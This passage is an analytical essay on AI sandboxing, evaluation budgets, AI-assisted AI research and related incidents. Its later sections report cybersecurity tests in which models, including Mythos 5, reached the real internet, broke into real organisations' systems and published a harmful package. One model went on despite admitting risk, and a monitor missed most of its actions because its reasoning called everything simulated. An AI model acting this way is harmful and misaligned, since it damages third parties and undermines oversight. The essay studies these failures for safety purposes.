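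### Abilities that never form

The reply is weakest for abilities that a sandbox prevents an AI from acquiring. Several philosophers think skills are distinguished by the practice people need to develop and maintain them. The pianist in the locked room learned to play somewhere else. A child who grows up in that room has no hidden musical skill, because the child never had the chance to develop one.

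The reply holds much better if developers confine an AI only after training than if they confine it during training. In the first case, it may even hold better for AI than for people. The pianist would be badly out of practice after ten years without a piano, but a model with fixed weights keeps what it learned for as long as somebody keeps the file. If the AI instead learned everything it knows in the sandbox, the sandbox may have limited its ability as well as its access, given Heylighen's view that intelligence needs a rich world.

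An AI that lacks an ability may still be able to learn it quickly, so it would be a mistake to design a sandbox on the assumption that the AI will never have it. How much this matters depends on whether learning the ability would take an afternoon or many months of training on many computers.

A sandbox can also withhold information that an AI needs to succeed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. One of the tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each question and got credit if any of them was right. In one condition, they could see whether each answer was correct, and in the other they could see only that it had been saved.

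Attempts after the first raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback indicated only whether to keep looking, with no hint about the correct answer. It also made a clear difference on a set of software repairs, but not on the other three benchmarks.

The feedback may have uncovered an ability or supplied part of one. A model that needs someone to tell it when it is right can find a correct answer but can't always recognize that it is correct. An AI must do both to improve its code, as Luna's mistakes showed. A sandbox that lets the AI edit its code but not test the result could therefore keep it from improving the code without hiding any ability the AI already had.

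### Abilities that depend on tools

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, from wide ones, which also depend on the surroundings. A cyclist whose bicycle has been stolen keeps the narrow ability to ride but loses the wide one. Where to draw this line for an AI is partly a matter of choice. If "the AI" means the weights, a tool is part of its surroundings, but if it includes the scaffold, a sandbox that removes a tool from the scaffold removes part of the AI.

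Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows how much an agent's surroundings can matter. Engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold in six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In the strictest setting, the system shut down any run that exceeded this amount even briefly, while the loosest setting had no limit.

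The score rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the loosest. Fewer crashes explain only some of this. Between the strict limit and three times that limit, the share of runs that failed because of the computing setup fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times the limit, such failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, more than 2 points of that rise would remain unexplained. The engineers found that the extra resources let the model use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software libraries.

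One task required fitting a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing a standard set of data-science tools, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed no extra tools. A model that fails this task under a tight memory limit may not know the method that uses less memory, or may know it but not have thought to use it. The failure looks the same in both cases, but only in the second does the model have an ability that it didn't use.

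The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that an agent's score on a version of SWE-bench could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. Anthropic's repeated attempts reduce the effect of this variation, but a difference of a point or two between two published scores may still be due only to luck or a larger computer.

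### What larger budgets reveal

The limit that researchers have studied most is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes as it works. McFadyen and colleagues raised this limit well above its usual level on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
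| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two large gains are averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a limit more than 600 times as high made almost no difference, so the usual limit was hiding little ability that this method could reveal. On software tasks, the usual limits were already generous. *More compute, more capability*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on such tasks by about 25%.

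These results count against the simple version of the reply, that any failure in a sandbox might conceal an ability. If a model still fails after the restrictions are loosened, that is fairly good evidence that it can't do the task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on a simulated network attack well before it had used its 100 million tokens, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that a raw score is enough if more spending barely changes it, but that evaluators need a measure that accounts for spending if the score keeps rising with it.

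### One model with two budgets

AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity exercise a model could complete with an 80% chance of success, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, the limit was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

Suppose an evaluator used only the smaller budget and gave this model several two-hour exercises. The model would probably fail more than a fifth of them, and the evaluator might decide that it was unreliable on work of that length. With the larger budget, the same weights would probably succeed more than 80% of the time. If S(b) is the share of tasks that a model solves within b tokens, then

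S(2.5 million) ≤ S(50 million)

because a task solved within the smaller budget is also solved within the larger one. The score at any cutoff is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with more. This assumes that a model gets credit for any correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

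The token budget was not the only limit on the model. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow at most roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. If tokens had been the only limit, 20 times as many should have raised the length of task the model could handle from 40 minutes to at least 13 hours, but it reached only 4 hours. The comparison is rough, because AISI's rule describes the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, not an 80% success rate. Still, it suggests that the larger budget revealed a good deal of hidden ability before the model reached a real limit.

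The model's successes should also be interpreted with caution. The designers had hidden a target in each exercise, so the model was looking for something that existed, and the software signaled when it had succeeded. Outside such an exercise, a model may use 50 million tokens looking for something that isn't there. An AI trying to improve its own code would have the same problem, since there would be no guarantee that a better version was within reach.

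### Success without the ability

Philosophers also describe the reverse of the packed glass, where a thing seems to have a disposition it lacks. In one of Lewis's examples, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone nearby who hates the sound would tear the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

Something similar happens in programming tests that use bugs people have already fixed. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the project's record of changes and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

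If the 63% applies to the run that scored 87.1%, about 55 of those points came from retrieved fixes. But the model's score fell by only 14 points when the fixes became harder to look up, so it must have been able to solve many of those tasks itself. A retrieved answer therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task without it. The lower score is a better guide to how the model would do on a bug nobody has fixed, though it may still understate the model's ability, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in this benchmark are broken.

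### The December 2026 network test

This affects how to interpret AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has used to test whether AI can carry out a cyberattack. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier test network, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

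GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Counting that run as a failure would have wrongly attributed a sandbox fault to the model.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model does well on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in every run. But more runs on the same network would not establish how well the model does on others.

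AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict what the models will do in cybersecurity, and it notes that the results don't reflect performance with those safeguards on. The publicly available model still has the abilities its safeguards restrict, just as a packed glass is still fragile. The test shows what the model could do without the safeguards, which someone needs to know to judge how much depends on keeping them on.

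Other conditions made success easier than it might be elsewhere. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company may have people who notice an intruder and respond, so the test is a less reliable guide to what would happen there, even though turning off the safeguards made it a better measure of the model's ability.

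Easy conditions alone can't explain the newer models' success if GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, had the same head start. There is also some evidence that the improvement carries over to real systems, though the results there were far from perfect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on tests with real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

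Breaking into computers is also an unusual ability, because using it successfully gives an AI more access. Playing the piano well doesn't help the pianist get out of the locked room, so the guard can consider the skill and the lock separately. A pianist who could also pick locks would be harder to keep from a piano. If a language-model agent's weights are on another machine that it can contact over a network, whether it can reach them depends partly on how good it is at breaking in. The woodcutter, which can only press keys in a game, would have far fewer ways to use such a skill.

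## What company records and incidents show

Models such as Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra normally can't read or change their own weights, which stay on their makers' servers. But the companies have them write much of the code for training and running later models. As with AlphaEvolve, a model can therefore help produce its successors without access to its own weights.

How much the models have sped up this work is harder to establish, since most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

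### Models that write code for later models

According to Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

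Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to speed up the code while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

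Claude has also run a research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale where 0% is the weak model's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

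It is less clear that Claude can choose a good direction by itself. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, this judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful as a second opinion when a researcher goes wrong, but a poor replacement for a researcher who is choosing well.

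For now, Anthropic's staff decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. This limits the total speed-up. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose coding is half of the work and becomes eight times as fast. The whole then goes only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would no more than double the pace. Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, because its staff struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

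### How much faster the research goes

OpenAI gives a similar account of who is in charge. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

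OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published in November, measured how unevenly the agents perform. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Of tasks that would take four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent can therefore have access to part of its own code and still fail to improve it, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with its scaffold.

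These figures don't measure how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside attempt to measure that. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

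Both numbers are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check how it reached them.

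A rival explanation is that Anthropic's models improved faster in late 2025 because of a one-time gain from training them to reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist raised this possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, noting that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak, and Anthropic's later speedup was of a similar size. METR itself thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly over what has happened since.

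Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the lab, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. These statements are in tension, but both could be true. If research problems get harder as models improve, AI might do a large share of the work and only keep progress at its old pace.

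### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p that it assigned to the fourth. They do this for each of the N pieces of a text and calculate

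loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower loss means better prediction, and e^(−loss) is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next piece of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. A model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 (roughly 50%). So a modest improvement in prediction can go with a very large change in what a model can do.

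METR analyzed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was slow. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, so the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but almost entirely through later stages of training, which this measure doesn't capture.

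The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing the research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggested that the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human discoveries and then used computing power it already had. gw presented this as the explanation to beat, without claiming it was definitely true. It fits the timing well, but the loss record alone doesn't show whether it is right, because a better training method lowers the loss by the same amount whether a person or a model thought of it.

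The measurement also has weaknesses. It uses a small amount of text from OpenAI's own codebase. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubted this. Other measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. If so, a model could predict text much better without a matching jump in its task scores.

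Pachocki wanted companies to use loss to agree on limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as a promise by each company not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The two companies therefore disagree about the best measure, but both want people to stay in control of AI that helps build AI. OpenAI's post also raised the possibility of an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

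### Four tests that reached the real internet

In all this research, people decide what leaves the sandbox. In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had been acting outside their sandboxes for hours without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and a longer assessment in September added a fourth. Each began as an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open, and they broke into real organizations' systems. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

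| Model | What it said about its targets | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Parts of a replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its token budget |

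Only two of the four models relied on the idea of a simulation, and Mythos 5 did so most persistently. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. When something looked real, Mythos 5 tended to treat it as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result it had received, one at a time and without the history. These copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, which shows that Mythos 5 was able to recognize the real internet. During the incident, it had clearly identified only 1% of them as such evidence.

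The research model tried harder to find out whether the internet it could reach was real. When its target went offline, it ran tests and decided that someone had copied the whole internet. It classified 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy of the model classified 66% that way. It later came across the name of a real company and stopped, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model give up without a penalty, it always gave up soon after the target went offline.

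Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. That company had nearly the same name as the fictional one, and the model assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. Stronger evidence that the company was real didn't change its behavior, but a clear note that access was forbidden stopped it completely. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, again because of a mistake in the setup.

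### What Anthropic concluded

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. Researchers met the same difficulty in the experiments on introspection.

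Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The evidence of recklessness is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers added evidence at one point in the transcript that the internet was real, the model said its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

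Training may have encouraged the mistake. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulations, so Anthropic thinks its models may lean toward concluding that they are in one when they are unsure. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 environments a model has met were simulated, and it then sees a clue that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it has reached the real internet are 100 to 999, or about one chance in eleven. The model would be right to think a simulation more likely, but a one-in-eleven chance of breaking into a real company is a very good reason to stop. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it went back to saying there was no risk, and it stopped or did less in only 7%.

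Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or had goals beyond the task. It could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it regretted leaving out some training tasks that taught models to accept failure. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models caused harm only after correctly saying that their surroundings were fake, so the test can't show how often they would make the same mistake on the real internet.

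### Being in a closed world and believing in one

Whether a simulated AI can act only on simulated things, as step 1 of the argument requires, depends on how the computers are connected, and a sentence in a prompt doesn't disconnect anything. Noninterference also depends on the system, regardless of what anyone believes about it. If the studio told the woodcutter that its village was sealed but left a cable plugged in, believing this would make the woodcutter's actions more dangerous.

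Operators can make the same mistake as the model. The people who ran these tests also thought the environment was closed, and the prompts repeated that error to Claude. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious. When Anthropic tested one of its existing automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

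These incidents also count against the hope that an AI unsure whether it has left a simulation will behave well in case its makers are watching. Mythos 5 instead concluded that nothing it did could hurt anyone. Another model might reason differently, but operators can't rely on this uncertainty to make an AI careful.

An AI can also act outside a test environment when nobody is mistaken about the setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. It also describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Stronger isolation might have helped in the first case, but the second test was not isolated from the internet.

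The four incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often models behave like this. They consisted of seven runs of tests from one outside partner, in which the models were supposed to attack something and some could not finish the task honestly. Anthropic chose what to publish about them and relied heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts. It has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

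The incidents also provide little evidence about whether a model would try to change itself. All four models were looking for a hidden piece of information in somebody else's computer, and Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to register an account. None of them rewrote its own weights. Internet access alone would not have let them do that, because they would still have had to find the servers that held the weights and get past the servers' security.
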